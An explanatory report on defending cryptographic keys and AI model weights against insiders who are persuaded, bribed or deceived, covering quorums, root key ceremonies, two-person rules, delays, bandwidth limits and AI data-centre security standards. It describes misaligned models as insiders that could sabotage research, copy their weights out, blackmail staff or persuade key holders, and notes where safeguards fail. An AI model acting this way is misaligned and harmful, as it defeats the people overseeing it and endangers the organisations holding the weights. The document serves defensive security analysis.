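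A seller who wanted only money got unverified network devices into classified systems, which suggests that a seller with worse intentions could have done the same. Sites usually check an HSM for an important key more carefully than they check network devices, but the buyers at the most sensitive sites had good reason to be careful too. Supply-chain rules, which the draft standard for SL5 also includes, are useful only if buyers follow them when a cheaper or faster supplier is available.

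### No known case of an AI system doing this

No AI system is publicly known to have obtained hardware to defeat a physical trust anchor, either on its own or under a criminal's direction. In known cases, AI agents have bought only consumer goods and services, and have hired people mostly for small tasks.

This is weak evidence about what will happen, because agents that shop for millions of people have existed for only a few months. An attempt might also be hard to recognise, because a seller's name and a delivery record might not show that an AI was involved. Purchases through the mainstream services are easier to trace. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a record of what each user approved, and the payment network can link the substitute card number to the cardholder.

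## Which safeguards hold when one person has been persuaded?

A rule requiring several key holders to agree can still stop an attacker who has persuaded one of them, provided the others get their information separately. Delays and limits on outgoing data can help even if the attacker has deceived everyone in the room, because software or hardware enforces them. But the attacker might still persuade someone who can change those settings.

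### Quorums and secret sharing

In a quorum, or k-of-n arrangement, any k of n key holders must act together. An HSM can enforce this by keeping the whole key inside and blocking its use until k holders have presented their cards. Alternatively, the owner can split the key by secret sharing, so that nobody can rebuild it from fewer than k shares.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method of secret sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, while one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 30, and calculates the shares:

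share = (42 + 30 × holder's number) mod 97

"Mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Holder 1 gets 72, holder 2 gets 5 and holder 3 gets 35. When holders 2 and 3 compare shares, they find a step of 30. Going back two steps from 5 gives −55, and adding 97 gives the secret, 42. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 96 fits a share of 72 with exactly one choice of random number. To require more than two shares, the owner replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine.

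IANA uses both arrangements for the internet's root key. Any three of seven crypto officers can activate the HSM. The key that protects the backups requires five of seven shares, and each share holder has to prove once a year that they still have theirs. Five persuaded share holders would also need the encrypted backups, which are in the equipment safe.

### What a quorum is worth

As an illustration, suppose that any three of five holders can use a key, and that each has a 5% chance of yielding to an attacker, independently of the others. The attacker succeeds if three, four or all five yield:

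10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

If each of five key holders independently has a 5% chance of being persuaded, the chance that at least three of them are persuaded is about 0.12%. The 5% is invented, since nobody has published a rate for real key holders.

The table repeats the calculation for other quorums. The third column adds a 1% chance of a single deception that convinces everyone. The last column shows how often too few holders would be available to use the key if each is unavailable 10% of the time.

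| Holders needed | Attack succeeds, independent holders | Attack succeeds, with a 1% shared deception | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |

A deception shared by all the signers makes the three-person quorum almost ten times weaker, and requiring a fourth or fifth signature barely helps. Bybit lost its money this way because three signers all trusted the same altered application. Once a quorum has about three members, an organisation probably gains more from giving them separate sources of information than from adding people.

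Repeated attempts also weaken a quorum. Over 200 independent attempts, a 0.12% chance of success per attempt becomes about 21%, and a 1.1% chance becomes about 89%. Those figures assume that nobody reports an attempt. If each of the five people approached has a 30% chance of reporting it, at least one does so 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If those who yield stay silent and the organisation halts everything after the first report, the attacker's total chance falls from 21% to about 0.07%, however many attempts were planned. With the shared deception included, it falls from 89% to about 1.3%.

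So in this example a working reporting system matters far more than an extra signature. A real reporting system is unlikely to be so reliable. The Tesla employee reported a bribe and the FBI acted on it, but a supervisor at the FBI dismissed the report about Hanssen's cash. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a US defence study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, though they may not have reported it.

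### The ceremony for the root key

IANA is part of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, and it runs its quorum in public. The participants meet about four times a year in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia, to sign the keys for a later quarter. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the 63rd ceremony for 12 November 2026. Besides the administrators, witnesses and crypto officers, IANA requires an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. It also tries to have a fourth crypto officer present in case one of the three can't take part.

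The equipment safe contains a laptop as well as the HSMs. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the laptop's operating system is on a DVD, which software can't rewrite. The administrator follows a script of many small steps, and witnesses add their initials and the time. In *Signing the root in public* (2025), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, an officer describes checking that the bags, seals and serial numbers are in order. The officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time, and the officers must stay while it is active.

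The participants also need to know what they are signing, and Bybit's signers did not. IANA checks the incoming keys against the previous set, or has known representatives of Verisign confirm them through a separate channel. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days and must expire within 180 days, so a mistaken one becomes useless within about six months.

*Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by IANA head Kim Davies (2020), explains that the designers worried most about access that nobody detects, because IANA can replace the key if it learns of a break-in. IANA therefore streams and records the ceremonies, publishes the scripts and software, and lets participants interrupt if something worries them. An attacker who had persuaded three officers would still have to go unnoticed by everyone else watching. In July 2026 an outside observer of this kind, a student with no role in the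 project, exposed an AI agent's malicious code.

Replacing the key is slow, though. IANA generated the current one in April 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN said that some systems had reportedly been affected and that it was still assessing the reports, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. After a break-in, IANA would have to replace the key much faster than in this planned change, and would probably disrupt more systems.

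### The lapses of 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff were replacing the locks on the safes when one lock failed and its safe would not open. At first nobody was sure whether the lock had broken or the controller had misremembered the combination. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. Three crypto officers were able to stay in town, and APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of them, reports that the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February. Davies also worried about stamina, since people who spend days in a windowless room may stop being civil to each other.

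Then the pandemic kept the officers from travelling to the April ceremony. Cancelling it was risky because the existing signatures expired at the end of June. Domain Incite, a news site about domain names, explained that after that date, networks that check signatures might have stopped finding the signed parts of the internet. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate PTI, which operates the key. The officers watched by video and could interrupt.

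Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a mailing list in March that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. The ceremony was public, and there is no sign that anyone misused the key. But for one day, a rule meant to involve outsiders depended on the operator's own staff. The officers live in different parts of the world to make collusion harder, but Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat".

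IANA can still bypass the quorum. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) says that if the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire, staff may drill open the deposit boxes, filming the event and signing statements about it. Staff had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned. The operator can therefore act without the officers, but the quorum makes it very hard to do so secretly.

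### Two people and a nuclear weapon

The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A guard watching a technician repair an HSM would probably not meet this second requirement, because they could see that nobody pocketed a part but might not know whether the technician fitted the right one.

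A personnel reliability programme selects the people who may do this work. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists criteria including mental alertness, emotional stability, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Certifying officials interview each candidate and weigh their conduct as a whole. People who later stop meeting the standards are removed from the duty, as Inside Defense notes. The checks continue because someone who was reliable when hired may become unreliable after a divorce or a gambling loss.

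The programme seems better suited to countering bribery and coercion than deception. About a quarter of known American spies had a personal crisis before their first act of espionage, and supervisors who keep watching have some chance of noticing one. But a stable, loyal and alert person can still believe a false work order.

In August 2007 both safeguards failed to prevent a serious mistake. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber in place of unarmed ones. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody realised for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing from Minot. Several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads. The crews all assumed that the missiles were unarmed, although nobody had deceived them. The second person in each pair didn't catch the mistake because both people had made the same assumption.

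In 2008, the Air Force discovered that it had also mistakenly sent parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan. Inside Defense reports that after these two mishaps it created a new command in 2009 to strengthen its nuclear programmes, and that the Defense Department's inspector general later gave the command's first three years a fairly positive review.

Another lapse was a failure to report colleagues. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that more than 90 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, or had known about the cheating and said nothing. These officers had passed the reliability programme and worked in pairs. The cheating came to light through a separate investigation into drugs. The case didn't involve unauthorised use of a weapon, but it suggests that the 30% chance of a report in the earlier example could be far too high among people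 who like and depend on each other.

### Delays

A delay works even if nobody recognises the attack when approving a change. RAND recommends that AI developers require at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change in the software that controls access to model weights, so that several people can see the change and block it. RAND was concerned about an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers and could propose and approve a change overnight. The delay would also help against persuasion, because an attacker couldn't use a false emergency to rush the approver, and a colleague's report could arrive before the approval.

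The right length for a delay depends on how quickly someone would notice a problem. Bybit's chief executive learned of the theft half an hour after signing. In the Binance theft of October 2026, the thieves took most of the money in about twenty minutes, by Donnelly's calculation. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice what the AI agent was doing, so a 24-hour delay might have expired before anyone noticed. A delay is also useless if everyone who could object sees the same false information. Bybit's signers could have waited a week and still seen nothing wrong in the altered application.

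The persuasion experiments don't show whether a persuaded person's new opinion would also weaken during a one-day wait. They found that AI's effect on opinions faded, but the follow-up came months later.

Some work can't wait, such as paying customers from an exchange's hot wallet or fixing a hospital's failed server. IANA largely avoids this problem by signing well ahead of time, which is why the jammed safe delayed a ceremony without interrupting the internet. Organisations that can plan their use of a key this way can tolerate much longer delays than those that use it every minute.

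### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are unusually large for something worth stealing. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that this gives defenders an advantage they don't have with emails or source code. If the connection out of a building can carry only a little data, a thief who controls every computer inside still needs a long time to send the weights out.

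Sending two terabytes takes about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second and about five years at 100 kilobits a second. A thief might not need all of it, however. RAND points out that a model can work fairly well with each weight stored less precisely, and that part of a model may be dangerous by itself. It advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The table shows both sizes and two limits that RAND suggests as examples for different levels of security.

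| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | Under 2 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years | 6 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (about 25 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (about 5 kilobits a second) | 100 years | 10 years |

Limits can also be set for each person. RAND gives the example of a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with no more than 50 accounts. One persuaded researcher would need about 17 years to take out 200 gigabytes, while all 50 together would need four months. The quota therefore protects much better against one disloyal or deceived researcher than against an attacker who has taken over everyone's accounts.

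These bandwidth limits don't protect small secrets. A 2,048-bit key would cross the 100-kilobit-per-second connection in about a fiftieth of a second, so keys need a hardware security module. A slow connection also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

### The experts' disagreement

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists in security and AI and reported a "heated debate" among them about such limits. Some considered the limits an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought the limits would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

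The disagreement may depend partly on which computers each expert had in mind. A server that stores weights for a few researchers can probably manage with a very slow connection, but a public service needs a faster one to send answers to its customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size they assume for a leading model. A limit on outgoing data just high enough to serve customers would therefore delay a thief by only about a day. They propose compressing the text, which would allow a lower limit.

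Their estimate makes limits look weaker than they are. Answers leave from many data centres, and each could have its own lower limit. A thief who used the whole connection would also make every customer's request fail for 24 hours, and a commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* asked whether nobody would notice. A thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only the spare capacity. Rinberg reports that Anthropic has adopted limits, so at least one leading developer evidently finds them practical.

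RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If each person has an independent 5% chance of yielding and any one of them could copy the weights, an attacker has a 64% chance of success with 20 people and over 99% with 100. RAND proposes letting most people work with a model without being able to copy it. This seems more realistic than dismissing most of the research staff, and it would also lower the chance of theft by reducing the number of people who could copy the weights.

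### Who can change the limit?

Anyone with the right administrator account can raise a bandwidth limit set in software, possibly from another country, but if a slow cable enforces the limit, somebody has to go into the room and replace the cable. RAND recommends the hardware limit for its higher security levels. It also recommends guarding the equipment so that one or two people cannot reach it without further approval. An AI system would then have to persuade several people, at least one of whom would have to do something conspicuous.

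Limits also change for good reasons, often in a hurry, so a fixed limit is only as firm as the procedure for amending it. For example, IANA has a rule that signatures may not expire more than 180 days ahead. On 7 April 2020, 16 days before the pandemic ceremony, it revised the rule so that it could sign nine months of keys at once. IANA made the change publicly and with the approval of ICANN's board, and it held back the extra signatures and released them three months at a time.

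One remedy is to make loosening a limit harder than tightening it, as the *Guillotine* proposal does with its administrators' votes. An organisation could apply a similar rule to its limits on outgoing data and add a delay before any increase takes effect. People would still have to judge whether the reasons for an increase were genuine, but several of them could spend days deciding, instead of one person deciding in a chat window.

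### Keeping key holders away from the AI

An AI system can't persuade a key holder it never communicates with. An organisation could therefore let some staff work with the system and give the keys to others, who would receive only a short written request in a fixed form. In the policy experiments, an AI limited to short, slow messages was still about as persuasive as champion debaters, so a form with a few fields would leave much less room for persuasion than even a short free-text message.

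Despite the separation, someone the AI system has persuaded can still make its case to a key holder in their own words, with the advantage of being a trusted colleague. Edward Snowden got credentials from colleagues who would presumably have refused a stranger. If the system can send email, it can also write to the key holders directly, unless the organisation controls its outgoing messages.

The people who understand a request best are often those who work with the AI system every day. Key holders kept at a distance from it may approve requests that they can't evaluate. The nuclear rule tries to prevent this by requiring both people to be able to recognise a wrong step. A third group that hasn't talked to the AI system could examine each request and explain it to the key holders. This would need another set of skilled staff, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether it works.

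### What the safeguards cost

All of these measures slow an organisation down. Officers, witnesses and an auditor can reasonably gather for a ceremony four times a year, but not every time a company releases software if it does so daily. RAND found that experts disagreed most about the measures that would noticeably harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. If a safeguard is too slow, staff will look for ways around it, which makes it easier for an attacker to persuade them that an exception is harmless.

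Lockout can be worse than delay. In the earlier table, a key that requires all five holders is unusable 41% of the time. An organisation can reduce that risk with a recovery procedure, as IANA has, but then has to protect the procedure as carefully as the key. For keys to the most sensitive weights, RAND instead recommends accepting that the loss of a few cards may destroy the data permanently.

Of these safeguards' drawbacks, the loss of staff trust is the hardest to measure. RAND suggests a reliability programme like the nuclear one for people with direct access to weights, along with occasional tests of employees' integrity. It acknowledges that how well such tests predict behaviour is unclear, though some have deterred misconduct. Employees who feel that their employer suspects them may be less willing to report a strange message, especially if they could lose their access by doing so.

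The Malmstrom officers' reasons for cheating suggest this is a real risk. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary at the time, said they cheated to get perfect scores, which commanders used to decide promotions, rather than to pass. In IANA's ceremonies, by contrast, the witness records an exception when a step goes wrong, and the ceremony can continue as long as somebody has properly witnessed and explained the deviation. A crypto officer who notices something odd therefore has little reason to keep quiet about it.

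## Do security standards for AI data centres cover this threat?

Security standards for AI data centres cover outsiders who bribe or deceive staff or plant someone among them, and some now count AI models as possible insiders. But they offer very little guidance on how to stop a model already in use inside a company from influencing the people who look after the hardware. The strictest standard is still a draft, and its supporters hope developers can have the facilities it describes by 2028 or 2029.

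### RAND's five levels

Most current work builds on the five security levels that RAND defined in 2024. These levels address the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. It included most of them because there was evidence that somebody had used the method in the real world, and a few because experts considered them likely or knew of them privately.

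Five of the 38 belong to a category called human intelligence. They are bribes and other cooperation, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, gaining leverage over a whole organisation (by investing in it, for example), and access that its own leaders have approved. Social engineering appears elsewhere in the list, next to password cracking, because RAND treats it mainly as a way to get credentials. RAND also warns that recruiters can lie about who they are and fit their story to what an employee already believes. Someone who thinks their company is too secretive might help for that reason, without feeling disloyal. An AI recruiter could use the same approach, and its target might never learn that it was an AI.

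Each level includes all the measures of the levels before it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures that involve people | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic training for new employees | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Regular training and drills; a log of visitors | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat programme; several people's approval for sensitive access | 2 |
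| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; personal protection for key staff | 8 |

RAND's security levels don't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company could therefore meet SL2 and still have no defence designed for an employee persuaded by an AI.

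The scale ranks attackers by their resources, such as money, expertise and staff. A model working inside a company doesn't fit it well, because the model may have no budget but starts with access that an outside group might spend months trying to get.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the two highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

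If most researchers work through software that prevents copying, the dispute over how many people should have access to the weights matters less for them than for the people who maintain that software or can get around it. An attacker would want to persuade someone in this smaller group, so a company should count that group separately.

One of RAND's SL5 measures is well suited to resisting persuasion, although its purpose is broader. It bans connecting any outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault in a working product. If an attacker tries to persuade someone at a careful site to make an exception, the organisation has already ruled it out.

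### The draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn the highest security level into requirements a company could build to. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with AI developers, data-centre companies and government specialists. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion.

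The design puts one isolated network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 network, is air-gapped from the rest of the world but can link several sites by encrypted lines. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit within one facility and may not be networked directly to another enclave. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

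The AI chips in an enclave must protect the weights even from the server they are plugged into. Each chip must have a hardware root of trust, a component that contains a secret identity built in by the manufacturer and supports the chip's other protections. The chip must accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, run only signed code, and be able to attest to what it is running. Chips on sale in March 2026 did not meet all these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a protected area in the server's main processor, and that chip makers still don't promise protection against physical attacks like those of 2025.

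All of this equipment sits in "Red Zones", which follow US rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden there. The ban would keep phones off desks, where they can pick up passwords from the sound of typing. It would also stop anyone outside from talking by video to staff working on the machines.

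The Task Force sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary employees to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and at SenL-4 and SenL-5 the company also interviews the person and their referees. From SenL-3 up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 employees must also give notice of travel, and custodians accept some restrictions after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

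Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Two people, including at least one custodian, must also authorise critical operations on the weights. The draft doesn't set a maximum number of custodians, so it doesn't settle the dispute among RAND's experts.

### Where the design still depends on people

If two enclaves need to exchange more data than the speed limit allows, somebody has to carry it on encrypted physical media. The limit can't protect data moved this way. Because the data is encrypted, a courier who is robbed or bribed gives away nothing readable. The people who authorise the copy and those who control the decryption keys matter more than the courier.

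Other parts of the design depend on people in similar ways.

| Part of the design | What the technology enforces | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between enclaves | Nobody can read the drive without the key | What to copy, and who may receive and decrypt it |
| Code for an enclave | The chips reject unsigned code | Whether the code is safe to sign |
| Data from outside | It waits in a separate area for automated screening | Whether data that the screening flags may enter |
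| Entry to a Red Zone | Interlocking doors stop people from following someone in | Whether a visitor's work is what it should be |
| Chip firmware | The chip rejects firmware its maker hasn't signed | What the maker signs |

Carrying drives could also become routine. Sites that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, and Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which staff would carry these updates on drives once a day. Each pair of sites would then make hundreds of handovers a year, so a strict network rule could weaken the human check on the drives used instead.

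More basically, the two-person rule fails if one false message deceives both people. On every long-distance line, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product can't defeat both. It doesn't require similar independence between the two people who authorise an operation, who may read the same message on the same screen. The NIST catalogue of controls on which the draft builds suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder, but rotation doesn't help when both people believe the same false story, as Bybit's signers did. The Task Force could apply its reasoning about encryption devices to people by requiring each person to confirm the request through a different channel.

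Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask whether companies can reach SL5 without government involvement. They also list unresolved legal questions, including whether the monitoring they want is feasible under privacy and background-check laws in California, where several leading developers are based. The draft would have a company's own security chief or site manager certify its buildings, but it leaves open whether this would provide meaningful assurance.

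Government help would probably make it easier to find applicants with hidden debts or ties to a foreign intelligence service. Like the nuclear reliability programme, it would do much less against deception.

### Models as insiders

Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could sabotage research or copy itself out. They describe this as a distinct form of insider threat. Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to it, but they expect later versions to address it. They argue that defences against hostile states already cover much of this threat.

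That argument is sound for theft, because the limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is trying to send the weights out, but it is weak for persuasion, because text takes up so little data. The strictest of RAND's example limits, about five kilobits a second, would let out roughly 100 words of plain text per second. An AI message of average length from the British policy experiments would get out in about three seconds.

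Staff would also have good reasons to read what the model writes. The draft is mainly intended for a developer close to automating its AI research, whose models would propose experiments and report results all day. Thiergart and colleagues consider that an advanced model might send hidden signals through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, and they require shielded racks, but they set no rules for what a model may write to the people it works with. To save bandwidth, they do suggest stripping out the model's reasoning and passing on only the necessary information, which would also leave the model less room to argue its case.

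In the memorandum *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) examine whether existing insider programmes at US government agencies and contractors cover AI models. They work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. Most of the official definitions they reviewed describe an insider as a person or personnel. But the US military has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test models in realistic settings before giving them access, monitor them continuously, and withdraw access from any that show disqualifying behaviour.

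They go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. A model can't physically steal a drive, and a travel report would reveal nothing about it. But their basic argument holds without an exact match, because insider programmes exist to address the harm that authorised access can lead to, and a model's access can lead to harm too.

For physical trust anchors, the larger problem is that their recommendations apply only to the model. Their list of worrying behaviour in research settings includes blackmail, which they classify as a possible leak of information. That is reasonable if the model carries out its threat. If the threat works, there may be no leak at all, and the harm comes from what the blackmailed employee does next. A programme that monitors the model might catch the message. It would also need a way for the employee to come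 forward without losing their job, and the memorandum doesn't propose one. (Pistillo and colleagues add that such behaviour in tests doesn't establish that models will behave the same way in use.)

### What other standards leave out

NIST has started work on its own guidelines. In July it published a draft for comment, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which analyses threats to the computing systems in an AI data centre. The draft excludes personnel, the site perimeter, the building and the supply chain, which NIST plans to cover in related work. But it includes a short discussion of insiders, in which Guo and Tomlinson write that the autonomy of AI agents makes them "insiders" as well.

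The draft's main remedies are technical. They include "zero trust", which means checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program at every request, and a hardware root of trust, such as a TPM. Neither would stop a persuaded administrator, who has a genuine identity and the right permissions. The draft also recommends that a person give final approval to critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. Its example is a company that deploys the wrong model by accident. A second look protects well against accidents, but somebody could deliberately persuade the approver, and the draft has no advice on protecting that person.

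The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used general security standards with the needs of data centres that train leading models. It concludes that none was designed for this purpose, so developers must either treat such a site as an ordinary data centre or improvise. The threats it names include "sophisticated insider threats", but the six main gaps it lists are largely technical. One is that existing standards don't adequately protect checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save in case a long training run fails. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, so everyone who can reach the backups should be counted among the people with access to the weights.

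That list may not include a personnel gap because the general standards already cover personnel. NIST's catalogue of controls has long included two-person authorisation and insider-threat programmes. These measures were written with human attackers in mind, but many should work whether a human or an AI is doing the persuading. However, they include no guidance on colleagues that are machines.

Protecting the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five further levels, ISL1 to ISL5. An insight can fit in a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and no chip, enclave or speed limit can stop someone who understands it from leaving the building with it. The paper therefore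 relies mainly on compartmentalisation, which means letting each person know only the part that their work requires. A persuaded researcher can then reveal only part of an idea.

These insights seem a much easier target than the weights for an attacker who can talk to staff, because a researcher has to be careful in every conversation, while a custodian only has to refuse one unusual request. If a developer spends heavily on enclaves but little on compartmentalising information, attackers may bypass the hardware and ask its staff how the model works.

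### What developers have promised

The published commitments that can be compared with RAND's levels are modest and date from 2025. In the middle of that year, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reviewed two leading developers' plans for models that could help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind planned to protect such models at SL2, which does not cover insiders of any kind, so its target did not extend to a bribed or deceived employee. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure or benchmark.

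Both were plans for future models, so they don't show how well either company protected its weights at the time, and companies often revise such policies. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but that this would probably become rarer. Keeping weights on a laptop fails even SL2 in RAND's benchmark, because that level allows weights only on servers.

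Anthropic has reportedly adopted limits on outgoing data, and hardware-enforced limits of that kind first appear in RAND's list at SL4. But the levels are cumulative, so a company with one SL4 measure may still lack something basic from SL2. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for contributions to the SL5 draft. This doesn't show that the two endorse all of the draft or that their companies meet it.

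A useful commitment would name the kinds of insider it covers. The word "insider" can mean a curious employee or a trusted administrator whom somebody has spent months deceiving, and the curious employee is much easier to defend against.

### Would stricter rules cost too much speed?

The strongest practical argument against SL5 is that it would slow research in a competitive industry. Researchers could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave, because all code must pass testing and be signed first. The one-facility rule conflicts with the growing practice of training models across data centres in different places, which Guo and Tomlinson describe at Microsoft. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rule. At the two highest security levels for protecting algorithmic insights, a company might have to restrict remote work, travel and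 communication, which many researchers would dislike enough to leave.

Nevo explains that no company wants to be the first to spend heavily on security, because it would fall behind rivals that don't and other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. He expects a full SL5 facility to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks the government would have to help build it.

He answers the objection about speed by proposing that the government and industry develop the chips, buildings and vetting procedures now, but use them only if a model becomes important enough to national security. Developing the option would not in itself slow anyone's research. The Task Force similarly wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft also lets researchers, and the models themselves, run experimental code in confined environments outside the enclaves without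 full human review.

This answers the objection for buildings and chips, which take years to develop and can wait unused, but it is less convincing for people. A theft of weights during the six months can't be undone. A vetting programme that starts late must cover staff who already have access, and an attacker may already have approached some of them. Habits such as reporting odd messages also take time to form.

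The measures that matter most against persuasion are among the less disruptive, because they would affect a small group of people and leave most research alone. These measures are requiring two custodians to confirm a request through separate channels, refusing emergency exceptions in advance, and giving staff a safe way to report an approach. Nevo also proposes quarterly government exercises against important AI systems, using methods that include social engineering and insiders' credentials. If the organisers included AI-written approaches and published the results, they could begin to measure how often trained custodians give in.
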